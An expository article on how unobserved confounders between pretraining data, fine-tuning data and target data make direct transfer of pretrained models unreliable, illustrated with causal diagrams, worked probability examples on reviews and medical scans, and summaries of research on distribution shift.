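# Unobserved confounders between pretraining data and downstream tasks, and why direct transfer fails

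## Background: pretrained models, transfer and causal diagrams

A sentiment classifier reads a text, such as a product review, and predicts whether its writer was pleased. Suppose a developer trains one on equal numbers of reviews from Amazon and Yelp, where 80% of the Amazon reviews are positive and 80% of the Yelp reviews are negative. Half of all the reviews are then positive, so the collection looks balanced. But if every review names its site, the classifier can be right 80% of the time by predicting positive when the text mentions Amazon and negative when it mentions Yelp. Suppose the developer then uses the classifier on newer reviews, where 60% of the Amazon reviews are negative and 60% of the Yelp reviews are positive. The same rule is now right only 40% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. This hypothetical example and its percentages come from *Causal Fine-Tuning under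 Latent Confounded Shift* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), whose experiments add artificial website tags to real reviews.

In this example, nobody recorded why the Amazon customers were happier. It may have been the kind of product or the kind of buyer. The cause, whatever it was, influenced both the text of the reviews and whether they were positive. A variable that influences both the input and the label is a confounder. It is unobserved if the data do not record it and the model's representation of the input does not fully reveal it.

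Unobserved confounders matter most in direct transfer, which means applying a prediction rule learned on one body of data, the source, to another, the target, without changing it. Any difference between source and target is called distribution shift. It is called latent confounded shift when it arises because an unobserved confounder has changed in frequency or in its influence on the input. A spurious correlation is one that holds in the source but need not hold in the target, such as the link between the word "Amazon" and a positive label.

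### How a pretrained model reaches a task

Few developers now train a model from scratch for each job. They start from a model that has already had pretraining, a first round of training on a very large general dataset. For the leading systems, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The job for which someone later uses the model is the downstream task. In medicine, for example, labelled scans are scarce and expensive, so researchers pretrain a model on a large collection, such as the everyday photographs of ImageNet, and then adapt it to a small set of scans (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, 2026).

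The part of the model that carries over is usually an encoder, which turns each input into a long list of numbers called its representation. The separate pieces of information in this list are its features. A developer can adapt the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labelled examples of the task and updating all its weights. Freezing the encoder and training only a final layer on its features takes less computation. If that layer is linear, it is called a linear probe. Yu and colleagues try both approaches with the language model BERT. In one version they freeze every layer and fit a linear classifier to BERT's representation of the sentence, and in the other they train the whole network. Frozen encoders can also perform well. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) report state-of-the-art object detection and image segmentation from a single frozen image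 encoder, ahead of specialised systems that had been fine-tuned throughout.

Zero-shot use requires no labelled examples of the task. The standard example is CLIP, an image model introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) and trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, trained to give matching images and captions similar representations and mismatched ones dissimilar representations. To classify a photograph, the user writes a phrase for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", encodes the phrases, and picks the one closest to the photograph's representation. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. This procedure is a linear classifier on the image features, with weights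 derived from the class names. On most datasets, a linear classifier trained on the same features with labelled examples was 10 to 25 percentage points more accurate, so the zero-shot classifier did not use all the relevant information in the features.

How well any of this works is a question people usually settle with a benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, break a benchmark down into a learning problem, a standard dataset with separate training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public ranking. The score is the model's average error on the evaluation part. What one would like to know is the expected error,

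R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where f is the model, X the input, Y the label and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer. The score is a good estimate of R(f) if the evaluation examples are independent of the model, are independent draws from a single distribution, and are numerous enough. The expectation E runs over that same distribution and no other. Had the developer in the opening example held back a fifth of the source reviews as a test, the crude rule would have scored about 80% on them, and the score would have been accurate, for the source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase "evaluation gap" for the general tendency of test results to mispredict performance in real use. It also blames outdated tests and models that have already seen the questions, so the gap is no measure of confounding by itself.

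### Three datasets, three ways in

A fine-tuned model is trained on at least two datasets, the pretraining corpus and the labelled fine-tuning set, and is then applied to the target data. Confounding can enter at each of these stages, so it helps to distinguish them.

The fine-tuning set is the familiar case of confounding. An unrecorded variable may influence both its inputs and its task labels, as with the reviews. The target contributes no training examples, but it has its own hidden variables, with their own distribution, and these determine whether an association learned earlier still holds.

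The possible confounders in a pretraining corpus depend partly on what serves as the label. For CLIP, the label is the caption. The photographer and the type of website the picture was taken for can influence both what the picture shows and what the caption mentions, so a caption can be confounded with its image just as a sentiment label can be with its review. For a language model, the label is the next word, and the writer's occupation or the period they wrote in can influence both that word and the words before it.

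Self-supervised image models such as DINOv3 learn from raw pixels. Their pretraining has no task label Y for the input to be confounded with, so it can cause problems downstream only through the features it keeps or drops. For example, a final layer trained on a frozen encoder cannot recover the detail that separates two diseases if the encoder has dropped it. The layer can also base its predictions on the make of the scanner if the encoder has kept that information.

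The encoder learns what to keep from a training task that uses no labels. In one common scheme, the developer makes two altered copies of an image, say with different crops and colours, and trains the encoder to give both the same representation, so that it learns to ignore the differences between them. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) analysed this kind of training for linear models. They found that training with labels removes irrelevant variation as the data grow, whatever the alterations, but training without labels does so only if the alterations match the irrelevant variation closely enough. Otherwise, the irrelevant variation remains even with unlimited data.

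Real encoders do retain information about how an image was made. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on 47 frozen encoders to predict how each image had been captured and processed. For the best caption-trained encoders, the classifiers picked the right JPEG compression level out of six more than 80% of the time. With 95% of each photograph masked to hide its content, they still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time for every caption-trained encoder, against 11% by chance. Self-supervised encoders generally retained less information about processing. Ramos and colleagues suspect this is because self-supervised training alters images heavily, which fits the theory.

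A camera's make is normally a nuisance factor, meaning that it changes the input but has no connection with the label. Ramos and colleagues found that traces of the make helped or hurt later predictions depending on how they correlated with the labels. Abdelsamea and colleagues mention a medical example, a pneumonia detector that relies on marks left by the imaging device.

A linear probe may even prefer the wrong feature. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that when several linear rules all separate the training examples perfectly, ordinary training with little or no regularisation favours the one that minimises

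Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ,

where λₖ is the variance of the representation along its k-th direction and vₖ the weight that the rule gives to that direction, after rescaling every direction to equal variance. Dividing by λₖ makes weight on a high-variance direction cheap. In a simulation they gave the model one feature that tracked the label closely and another that agreed with it for only 90% of the training examples but was stretched fivefold. The fitted rule leaned on the stretched one, and used irrelevant noise to memorise the exceptions. How much this matters in practice depends on whether spurious features really are the high-variance ones, an idea that Holstege and colleagues take over from earlier work.

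Biases learned in pretraining can survive fine-tuning. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet before pretraining. They then retrained only the last layer on other image collections, none of which contained the square. Pasting the square onto test images still caused errors. Full fine-tuning weakened the effect but did not remove it. A linear model illustrates the reason. Each training step changes its weights only along directions present in the fine-tuning examples, so if the square never appears in them, its weight keeps the value it had after pretraining.

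Salman and colleagues also placed the square at random across the classes of the fine-tuning set, so that it predicted nothing. This removed the bias from the fully fine-tuned model, but only partly from the one with the frozen encoder. Wang and Russakovsky (2023) are more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. Their fine-tuned models also inherited bias, but fairly small changes to the fine-tuning set corrected it, often with negligible loss of performance. The difference may be partly due to how many weights fine-tuning can change. Both corrections require knowing which feature to balance, and nobody knows this when the confounder is unobserved.

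### What a classifier estimates

P denotes the source distribution and P* the target distribution. A standard classifier estimates P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input, and predicts the most probable label. *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition* (Mao, Xia and colleagues, 2022) starts from the same description. In the opening example, if the input is only the website's name, P(positive | Amazon) = 0.8 and P*(positive | Amazon) = 0.4.

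P(Y|X) is the share of positive labels among inputs X in a population. It does not distinguish reasons for a label from coincidental associations. In the source data, "works perfectly" and "Amazon" both raise the probability of a positive label, so a classifier trained to minimize source error should use both. A short proof can show when P(Y|X) must change between source and target, but it requires a way to describe how the data are generated.

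### Causal diagrams

A structural causal model is a set of equations that say how each variable arises from its causes, together with a probability distribution over the causes that nobody observes. In the version that Mao and colleagues use for image recognition, with the letters changed to match those above, there are two equations:

X ← f_X(U, N)
Y ← f_Y(X, U)

U is the hidden variable that affects both the input and the label, and N represents the nuisance factors, which affect only the input. The leftward arrow means "gets its value from". It is stronger than an equals sign because it also means that changing the right side would change the left, but not the reverse.

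In the diagram for these equations, U is at the top, in a dashed circle because it is unobserved, with X below it on the left and Y below it on the right. Arrows run from U to X, from U to Y, and from X to Y. (N, which would be connected to X by its own arrow, is usually left out.) For the reviews, U is whatever led to the purchase, X is the text and Y is the sentiment label. Because U is a common cause of X and Y, the two would vary together even without the arrow between them.

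The direction of the arrow between X and Y is an assumption about which one causes the other. Mao and colleagues draw it from image to label because a person looks at the image and then labels it, and they note that earlier work often had the label producing the image. Yu and colleagues likewise let the text influence the label and rule out the reverse. But when a customer gives a product one star and then writes a review explaining why, an arrow from label to text seems at least as natural.

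An intervention, written do(x), sets the input to the value x from outside. It replaces f_X with the constant x in the equations and removes every arrow into X from the diagram, including the one from U. P(Y|do(x)) is the distribution of the label in the altered system. If we take random reviews from the balanced source and replace the website's name in each with "Amazon", and the name has no effect of its own on the label, half of the reviews are still positive. So P(positive | do(Amazon)) is 0.5, although P(positive | Amazon) is 0.8, and the common cause accounts for the whole difference of 0.3. The operation is clear for a single word, but Yu and colleagues concede that it may not be well defined for a whole raw text, since there are many ways to "set" a review and they need not have the same effect.

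Two unrelated causes of the same effect become related when we look only at cases where that effect occurred. Suppose a patch of a chest X-ray looks pale exactly when the lung is diseased, the exposure was too low, or both. For simplicity, suppose also that disease and low exposure each occur half the time, independently of each other. Among all patients, the chance of disease is one in two whatever the exposure. Among patients with a pale patch, it is two in three. If the exposure for one of these patients was normal, the lung must be diseased; if it was too low, the chance of disease is one in two. Exposure is therefore informative about disease among patients with a pale patch, even though neither affects the other.

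Collecting data can have the same effect, because choosing which examples to keep is also a way of conditioning. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) applies this to language models. It treats the prompt as a common effect and argues that selection in the pretraining data creates a correlation between the events in a prompt and particular answers, which the model then carries into its downstream predictions.

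The same thing happens in the small diagram once there are two datasets. Mao and colleagues add a switch, S, which is 0 in the source and 1 in the target, with an arrow into X because the datasets differ in how their inputs are generated. X is now a common effect of S and U, which are independent but generally become dependent when we condition on X. Since U also influences Y, the label then depends on which dataset the input came from, even for identical inputs. Intervening on X would remove the arrows into it from both S and U, but a classifier that estimates P(Y|X) conditions on X, which leaves both arrows in place.

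## When a missing factor is a confounder and when it is not

Every dataset leaves things out, and many of the omissions are harmless. A missing factor is a confounder only if it connects the input with the label in a particular way, and correlations alone cannot establish whether it does. Epidemiologists traditionally called a variable a confounder if it was associated with the exposure (here the input X) and, among people with the same exposure, with the outcome (here the label Y). *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) explains why this test is inadequate. Adjusting for some variables that pass it introduces bias where there was none. This can happen when a variable has two hidden causes, one of which also affects X and the other Y. The variable is a common effect of these causes, like the pale patch on the X-ray, so conditioning on it creates an association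 between them.

Their own definition uses sufficient sets of variables. A set is sufficient if, among cases that agree on all its members, any remaining association between X and Y comes from the effect of X on Y. A confounder is a variable that precedes X and belongs to at least one sufficient set with no superfluous members. In the diagram with arrows from U to both X and Y, U alone is such a set, so the definition agrees with the simpler one used so far.

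The two definitions differ when the influence passes through an intermediate step, as it can with lighting. If people photograph cats and dogs at night equally often, lighting is a nuisance factor. But if one contributor supplied most of the dog photographs and works only at night, that person influences both the animal and the light, and so is a confounder under the simple definition. Lighting does not meet that definition because it does not influence which animal is in the picture. VanderWeele and Shpitser's definition counts both the contributor and the lighting as confounders, because comparing only photographs taken in the same light removes the misleading association just as well as comparing only photographs by the same person. This wider definition is useful here because the light is visible in the image even if nobody recorded who took it.

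Writing style works the same way. A formal tone is a nuisance factor if formal writers are pleased as often as anyone else. If older customers write more formally and also like the product more, age is a confounder that affects the text through its formality. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) gives a similar example, in which reviews of pizza tend to be positive and reviews of sushi negative, although swapping the words would not change a review's sentiment. It also separates two meanings of "spurious", non-causal and non-robust. Confounding makes an association non-causal, but the association becomes non-robust only if the confounder or its influence later changes.

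"Domain", meaning the site or dataset an example came from, stands for several causes at once. If a developer pools notes from two hospitals with different rates of a disease, the hospital is associated with both the wording and the diagnosis, so it confounds the pooled data. If all the notes come from one hospital, the hospital is constant and cannot create a correlation between them. Moving the model to a second hospital is still a distribution shift, and a factor that varied within the first hospital may still have confounded the training data.

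### Three diagrams

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) classifies shifts by which variables the hidden variable U directly affects. In each of its diagrams, the distribution of U differs between source and target.

**U → Y → X.** The season affects how many patients have flu, and flu causes fever. This is label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays fixed. Suppose 90% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have a fever. If the share of patients with flu falls from 50% to 10%, the share of feverish patients who have flu falls from 90% to 50%. P(Y|X) has changed, so direct transfer gives the wrong probabilities. If the new rate P*(Y) is known, they are easy to correct by multiplying the old probability of each label by P*(Y)/P(Y) and rescaling so that they sum to one. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a software library for testing text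 classifiers, mistakenly lists P(Y|X) as the quantity that label shift preserves, which is the condition for covariate shift.

**U → X → Y.** Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the example of radiologists who outline tumours on brain scans. The patients' ages (U) affect the scans (X), and the outlines (Y) depend on the scans. This is covariate shift, in which P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays fixed, so a rule learned in the source remains correct in the target. Castro and colleagues add that the source must cover the kinds of scan found in the target, and that the model must be flexible enough, because a model that is too simple fits the scans common in the source at the expense of the others. They also note that the radiologists may know the diagnosis when they draw. In that case the disease influences both the scan and the outline, and P(Y|X)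 may change.

When **U → X and U → Y**, U is a confounder. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives the example of a treatment X, recovery Y and unrecorded disease severity U. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Treatment raises the chance of recovery by ten percentage points in both groups, from 40% to 50% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones. Half of the source patients are severe cases, compared with only 10% in one target. In a second target, severe cases are as common as in the source, but doctors treat half the patients in each group.

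| | Source | Target with fewer severe cases | Target where treatment ignores severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, of all patients | 50% | 26% | 50% |
| Recovered, of all patients | 65% | 79% | 65% |
| Treated, of those who recovered | 45% | 26% | 54% |
| Recovered, of the treated | 58% | 78% | 70% |
| Recovered, of the untreated | 72% | 79% | 60% |

When severe cases become rarer, P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) all change. Only P(X, Y|U), the distribution within each level of severity, stays fixed, and estimating it requires a record of severity. In the source data, the treatment looks harmful because doctors give it mainly to the sickest patients. In the target data, which has fewer severe cases, it looks roughly useless. The treatment's effect is the same in both, but observational data alone cannot establish this when the confounder is unobserved, as *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*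 points out.

*Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) formally states the assumption behind this case, that P(U) changes while every distribution of the recorded variables given U stays the same. The target where treatment ignores severity violates this assumption because P(X|U) changes while P(U) and P(Y|X, U) stay the same. Yu and colleagues deliberately include such cases in latent confounded shift. In the table, the shares of patients who were treated and who recovered are the same as in the source, so a developer who monitored inputs and labels separately would not notice that the treated now do better than the untreated, where before they did worse.

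A hidden variable can also change P(Y|X) without being a confounder. If the doctors had always assigned treatment by coin toss, severity would be unrelated to the input, but both treated and untreated patients would recover more often in a population with fewer severe cases. Changes in how people assign labels can have the same effect. Castro and colleagues call it annotation shift when health centres grade the same image by different standards, and they suggest recalibrating the labels or redoing some of them.

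### Recognising the diagram from data

Real shifts seldom involve only one of these changes. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), Schrouff, Harris and colleagues call a shift compound if the move from source to target directly affects several variables. They note that this often happens because an unobserved variable affects them all. For example, a new imaging device can change the images, and if it is more available to some groups than others, it also changes who the patients are and how ill they tend to be.

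Schrouff and colleagues tested for such shifts one variable at a time. They reweighted the data so that the variable's known causes had the same distribution in source and target, then tested whether the variable still differed. They applied this to a classifier of skin conditions trained on 12,024 cases from the United States and tested on 1,843 from Colombia. The patients' ages differed, three of 27 condition categories differed in frequency after adjusting for age and sex, and the images differed even after adjusting for age, sex and condition. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups grew from about 1 percentage point to about 13. They also found a compound shift in hospital records between general and cardiac intensive care units. These tests show that several variables changed, but they do not show that a single hidden variable caused all the changes.

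Reddy and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from similar evidence. In eight tabular datasets, covering subjects such as hospital readmission, income and food stamps, they estimated how much information the environment (for instance, the state a household lives in) gives about the inputs, about the labels, and about each given the other. All four quantities were significantly above zero in every dataset, which they take as a sign of hidden confounding. But several separate changes could produce the same pattern. The estimates are also doubtful, because the one for changes in P(Y|X), the labels given the inputs, is around 2 in seven of the eight datasets, and nothing can give more than one bit of information about a yes-or-no label.

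In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about inferring causes from statistics. P(Y|X) can change because the process that produces the label has changed, because a hidden confounder has shifted, or because of how people selected the data. These causes look alike but need different remedies. In their fictional example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital, and reweighting the training patients hardly helps. The second hospital uses different monitors, so the solution is to calibrate the measurements.

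### Three senses of "absent from the training data"

A factor can vary in the source without anyone recording it. One example is the unknown reason why Amazon's customers were happier. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) gives other examples in its discussion of variables external to the text, namely the attributes of the people who write or label texts. The source data contain the effects of such a factor mixed with other effects, and a record of the factor would let an analyst separate them.

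A missing factor may instead have stayed constant in the source data. If contributors took every photograph in daylight, lighting cannot correlate with the label, but the data contain no example of a cat at night. The developer needs new photographs taken at night, because recording the lighting of the existing ones would only add "day" to every entry.

The information may also have been in the raw input but lost in the model's representation of it. Lin and colleagues consider this almost inevitable when a model reduces text to a list of numbers, and they bound the resulting loss. Suppose an encoder reads only the first 300 words of each review, and long reviews give their verdict at the end. A person who reads the whole review can determine the label from the verdict in any population. The model's best guess depends on how often reviews with similar openings end in a favorable verdict, which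 may differ between products. So P(Y|X) can be the same in source and target while P(Y|h(X)) differs, where h(X) is the representation. The writer's opinion shapes both the opening and the verdict, which makes it an unobserved confounder for the model but not for the human reader. An encoder that reads the whole review would solve the problem without any new records.

Conversely, a representation can fully reveal a factor that nobody recorded, in which case predicting from X is equivalent to predicting from X and U. For example, a review that names its website identifies the website, but not why the site's customers were happy.

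### Familiar inputs and new inputs

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of shift to find out which failures pretraining can address. In an in-support shift, the source could reasonably have produced any of the target's inputs. Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs, and in the source 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, while in the target these proportions are reversed. This shift is in-support because every combination of animal and setting also occurs in the source. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the rule "indoors means cat" is right 90% of the time in the source and 10% in the target. In an out-of-support shift, the target contains inputs the source could not reasonably have produced, such as night-time photographs when the source has only daytime ones.

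Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, turn a similar distinction into two measurements. They consider features z that do not determine the label, such as the setting of a photograph. With p for the source and q for the target, diversity shift is

D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz,

taken over features that occur in only one of the two. Correlation shift is

D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz,

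taken over features that occur in both. The square root reduces the weight of features that are rare in either. For the reversed cats and dogs, with the setting as the feature, diversity shift is 0 and correlation shift is 0.8. For day and night, with lighting as the feature, diversity shift is 1 and correlation shift is 0.

Most of the image datasets that Ye and colleagues measured had mainly one kind of shift. PACS, which mixes photographs with drawings and paintings, had mainly diversity shift. Colored MNIST, where the colours of handwritten digits match the labels in training and mismatch them in testing, had mainly correlation shift. They also found some correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a later collection that looks almost the same. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say that purely in-support shifts are hard to find in natural data, because even a collection of sketches includes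 a few that could pass for photographs. They therefore trained a classifier to tell source images from target images and used its output to split each target dataset into in-support and out-of-support parts.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) relates diversity shift to covariate shift, and correlation shift to a change in a hidden variable that drives both features and labels. This is a helpful guide, but the match is not exact, because the support in question is that of the inputs, and a hidden confounder U has its own support. For example, a new group of customers might write reviews indistinguishable from the old ones but mean something different by them. The value of U would then be new, but checking the inputs would not reveal it.

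### Selection as another route

Selecting which examples to keep can also create an association between input and label, even without a common cause. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) imagine a training set limited to films with at least 100 reviews. Suppose half of all horror films and half of all romantic comedies are good, so genre does not predict quality. If every romantic comedy gets at least 100 reviews but only the good horror films do, then every horror film in the training set is good. A model trained on this set will learn to predict high scores for horror and will be wrong about horror films with fewer reviews.

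Not all selection creates a spurious association between X and Y. Castro and colleagues distinguish three cases. If staff discard blurred scans, selection depends only on X, and P(Y|X) is the same among the remaining scans as in the whole population. If a developer balances the classes, selection depends only on Y, P(X|Y) is preserved, and the result resembles label shift. The spurious association arises when both X and Y, or causes of each, affect which examples are included. Castro and colleagues give curated benchmark datasets as an example, which is a concern because developers rely heavily on benchmarks.

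Selection needs to be distinguished from confounding because the statistical condition that a robust predictor should satisfy can depend on which of them produced the association, as Veitch and colleagues prove. A single dataset is generally not enough to tell them apart, so *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth, 2026) compares several. When a hidden confounder changes, the variables it directly influences shift, but the other causes of those variables do not. When a selection rule changes, everything upstream of the selection shifts. Suppose that recorded income affects spending. A change in a hidden influence on spending alters how much people spend at each income but not the distribution of incomes. A change in a rule that keeps only big spenders in the dataset alters both the spending at each income and the distribution of incomes.

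The method requires a causal diagram of the recorded variables, and it assumes that each mechanism changes independently and in fewer than half of the comparisons between datasets. It is of little use for an ordinary classifier, which has only an input and a label. A hidden confounder shifts both the input and the label, and so does a change in selection that depends on both. The method treats any pattern of shifts that includes every upstream variable as selection, so it would mistake the confounder for selection.

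### When the source is on record

Sometimes the developer does know where each example came from. Tan and colleagues study this case, which they call provenance shift. Their Z is the source of an example, such as a hospital. It influences both the text X and the label Y, and P(Y|Z) changes between training and use. In one of their examples, a model learns to detect mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites. One site first selects patients likely to have such mentions, then switches to its ordinary flow of patients. The model then overestimates substance abuse in that site's notes. Here the rate within the site changes, whereas in the severity example with fewer severe cases, the mix of patients changed and recovery rates within each group did not.

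The toolkit creates such shifts artificially by resampling existing data. It measures the link between source and label by

log α = log [P(Y=1|Z=1) / P(Y=1|Z=0)],

with logarithms to base 10. Tan and colleagues trained their models at −0.6, where about 20% of the examples from one source and 80% from the other were positive, much like the Amazon and Yelp reviews. They then tested at values from −1 to 1, keeping the overall shares of positive labels and of each source at one half. Their measure was worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of source and label has the most errors.

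At +0.6, with the link reversed, ordinary training reached an average worst-group accuracy of 0.57 across three datasets. Discarding examples until the source no longer predicted the label raised it to 0.65, and none of the more elaborate methods averaged above 0.62. On hospital notes used to predict death, discarding examples raised worst-group accuracy from 0.37 to 0.47, which is still less than half. Stopping training at a different point did not fix the ordinary models either. Accuracy on data like the training set predicted accuracy under the reversed link poorly, but log α in the test data predicted it well, with R² between 0.86 and 0.97.

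A developer can run this kind of test and balance the data only if Z is known during training. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that if the source is entirely hidden and has no proxy, nobody can identify a change in P(Y|Z). They tested only two sources at a time, and balancing by discarding examples soon leaves too few when there are many rare categories. Even when the hospital is known, balancing the labels within each hospital removes only the link between hospital and label. If sicker patients within a hospital also have longer notes, the model can still learn to use length.

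## Why a changed hidden variable breaks the learned rule

A variable that nobody recorded still affects what a classifier learns, because P(Y|X) is an average over that variable's possible values:

P(y|x) = Σᵤ P(y|x,u) P(u|x).

The first factor is the probability of label y for input x when the hidden variable equals u. The second is the share of examples with input x that have that value. In the reviews example, P(positive | Amazon) averages over the kinds of customer who write on Amazon, weighted by each kind's share of the reviews there.

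The argument against direct transfer has four steps:

1. P(y|x) equals this sum in both source and target.
2. The first factor, P(y|x,u), is the same in both.
3. The second factor, P(u|x), differs between them.
4. So P(y|x) generally differs too.

Step 1 is the law of total probability, which holds for any variable U, confounder or not. Steps 2 and 3 are assumptions about the world. By Bayes' rule, P(u|x) is proportional to P(x|u)P(u), so P(u|x) can change because some values of the hidden variable become more or less common, or because the hidden variable's influence on the input changes.

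Two published propositions deal with a change in the influence on the input. Yu and colleagues keep P(U) and P(Y|X,U) fixed, let P(X|U) change, and conclude from the sum above that "in general" P(y|x) ≠ P*(y|x). Mao and colleagues make the same assumptions about images and their labels, but their proposition says outright that P*(Y|X) ≠ P(Y|X). Taken literally, that is too strong. If U has only two values, the difference between target and source is

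P*(y|x) − P(y|x) = [P(y|x,U=1) − P(y|x,U=0)] × [P*(U=1|x) − P(U=1|x)].

This is zero if U makes no difference to the label once the input is known, or if the input is equally strong evidence about U in both settings. If U has more than two values, several changes can also cancel out. These exceptions are why the claim holds only "in general". *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* has a matching proposition that P(y|x) "may" change when the hidden variable's frequency changes.

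### One example, two changes

Suppose U is the type of hospital (1 for a specialist centre, 0 for a general hospital), X is a small mark that some scanners leave on the image, and Y is the disease. The mark has no effect on the disease. It appears on 90% of scans from specialist centres and 10% of scans from general hospitals. The disease affects 80% of patients at specialist centres and 20% at general hospitals. These numbers are invented.

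In the source, half the scans come from each type of hospital. Of the scans with the mark, 90% are then from specialist centres, so the share with the disease is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

Without the mark, the probability of disease is 0.26. The most accurate classifier that uses only the mark predicts disease whenever the mark is present, and it is right 74% of the time.

In Case A, only 10% of the target's scans come from specialist centres, and everything else stays the same. General hospitals now supply nine times as many scans as specialist centres, but their scans are one-ninth as likely to carry the mark. A marked scan is therefore equally likely to come from either, and P*(Y=1|X=1) is 0.50. In Case B, each type of hospital still supplies half the scans, but the two have swapped scanners, so the mark now appears on 10% of specialist scans and 90% of general ones. P*(Y=1|X=1)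 is then 0.26.

| | Source | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with the mark | 50% | 18% | 50% |
| Patients with the disease | 50% | 26% | 50% |
| Disease among marked scans | 74% | 50% | 26% |
| Disease among unmarked scans | 26% | 21% | 74% |
| Accuracy of predicting disease from the mark | 74% | 74% | 26% |
| Diseased patients the rule finds | 74% | 35% | 26% |

The rule fails completely in Case B, but its accuracy in Case A is unchanged because it is right for 74% of patients in both specialist centres and general hospitals, whatever the mix. If those two rates differed, the accuracy would have changed. When P(Y|X) changes, the old prediction for an input becomes worse than the alternative only if the probability of the predicted label falls below one half. In Case A, that probability falls only to one half for marked scans. If the specialist share fell to 5%, the rule would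 still be right 74% of the time, but calling every patient healthy would be right 77% of the time.

The probabilities are wrong in both cases. In Case A, a patient whose marked scan is rated 74% likely to show disease has a real chance of 50%, a difference that could matter a lot if the next step is a biopsy. The rule also finds only 35% of the diseased patients, because most of them are now in general hospitals, where scans seldom have the mark. A developer who tracked only accuracy would miss both problems.

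Data from real hospitals also show that a shift does not always reduce performance. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) compares models trained on a hospital's own data with models trained on another hospital's. It measures performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. More often than not, the outside data made performance significantly worse. But data from the same outside hospital lowered AUC by 0.04 for one hospital and raised it by 0.06 for another. These figures do not isolate confounding, because hospitals' datasets differ in more than their hidden variables, but they are a reason not to assume that a change in P(Y|X) will make a model do worse.

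Theory on posterior drift studies learning when P(Y|X) differs between source and target. *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification* (2019) shows that the value of source data depends on how the two conditional probabilities are related, particularly on how clearly the source separates the classes where the target does. The source data still lead to a best prediction for every scan in Case A, but to the wrong one for every scan in Case B, where a handful of labelled target scans would be enough to reveal the reversal.

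### Why more source data does not help

With 100 marked scans from the source, an estimate of P(Y=1|X=1) has a standard error of about 0.044, and with 10,000 it is about 0.004. As the number of scans grows, the estimate approaches 0.74, which is the true probability in the source but not in either target.

No method can solve this problem with source data alone. Suppose one target is identical to the source and another is as in Case B. Both fit the causal diagram and the source data, however much of it there is, but the correct answers are 0.74 and 0.26. A method that uses only source data must give the same answer for both, so it will be off by at least 0.24 for one of them. In causal inference terms, P*(Y|X) is not transportable, which means it cannot be computed from source data and the stated causal assumptions. Unlabelled scans from the target would not distinguish the two cases either,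 because half of them have the mark in both.

A more general limit comes from Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the true ones and grows as they move apart. For any model, they prove that

source error + target error ≥ I(Y; S | X) / (1 − α),

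where S says which dataset an example came from and α is the smaller dataset's share of all the examples. I(Y; S | X) is the information that S gives about the label once the input is known, and it is zero only if P(Y|X) is the same in both datasets. In Case B, with datasets of equal size, the right side is about 0.35 bits. A model that answers "50%" for every scan reaches this minimum, with an error of 0.17 bits in each place. A model that fits the source perfectly has no error there and 0.72 bits in the target. So once a flexible model has learned the source well, learning it even better cannot remove the target error.

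Reweighting the inputs has the same limitation. Developers often handle a change in P(X) by giving more weight to the source examples that resemble the target. But if marked scans count double, 74% of them still have the disease. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) makes this point about systems that learn by copying an expert's demonstrations. When an unobserved confounder shifts, the bias is inside the conditional probability, and no reweighting of the inputs can reach it. (Weighting by U itself could, in Case A, if someone had recorded it.)

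One experiment seems to contradict this, because more source data apparently did help. Yu and colleagues tagged words in real reviews so that the tag matched the label 90% of the time in training. When that correlation changed, ordinary fine-tuning did worse than a method they had designed to handle the change, but the gap narrowed as they added training data and was insignificant at about 7,000 examples per class.

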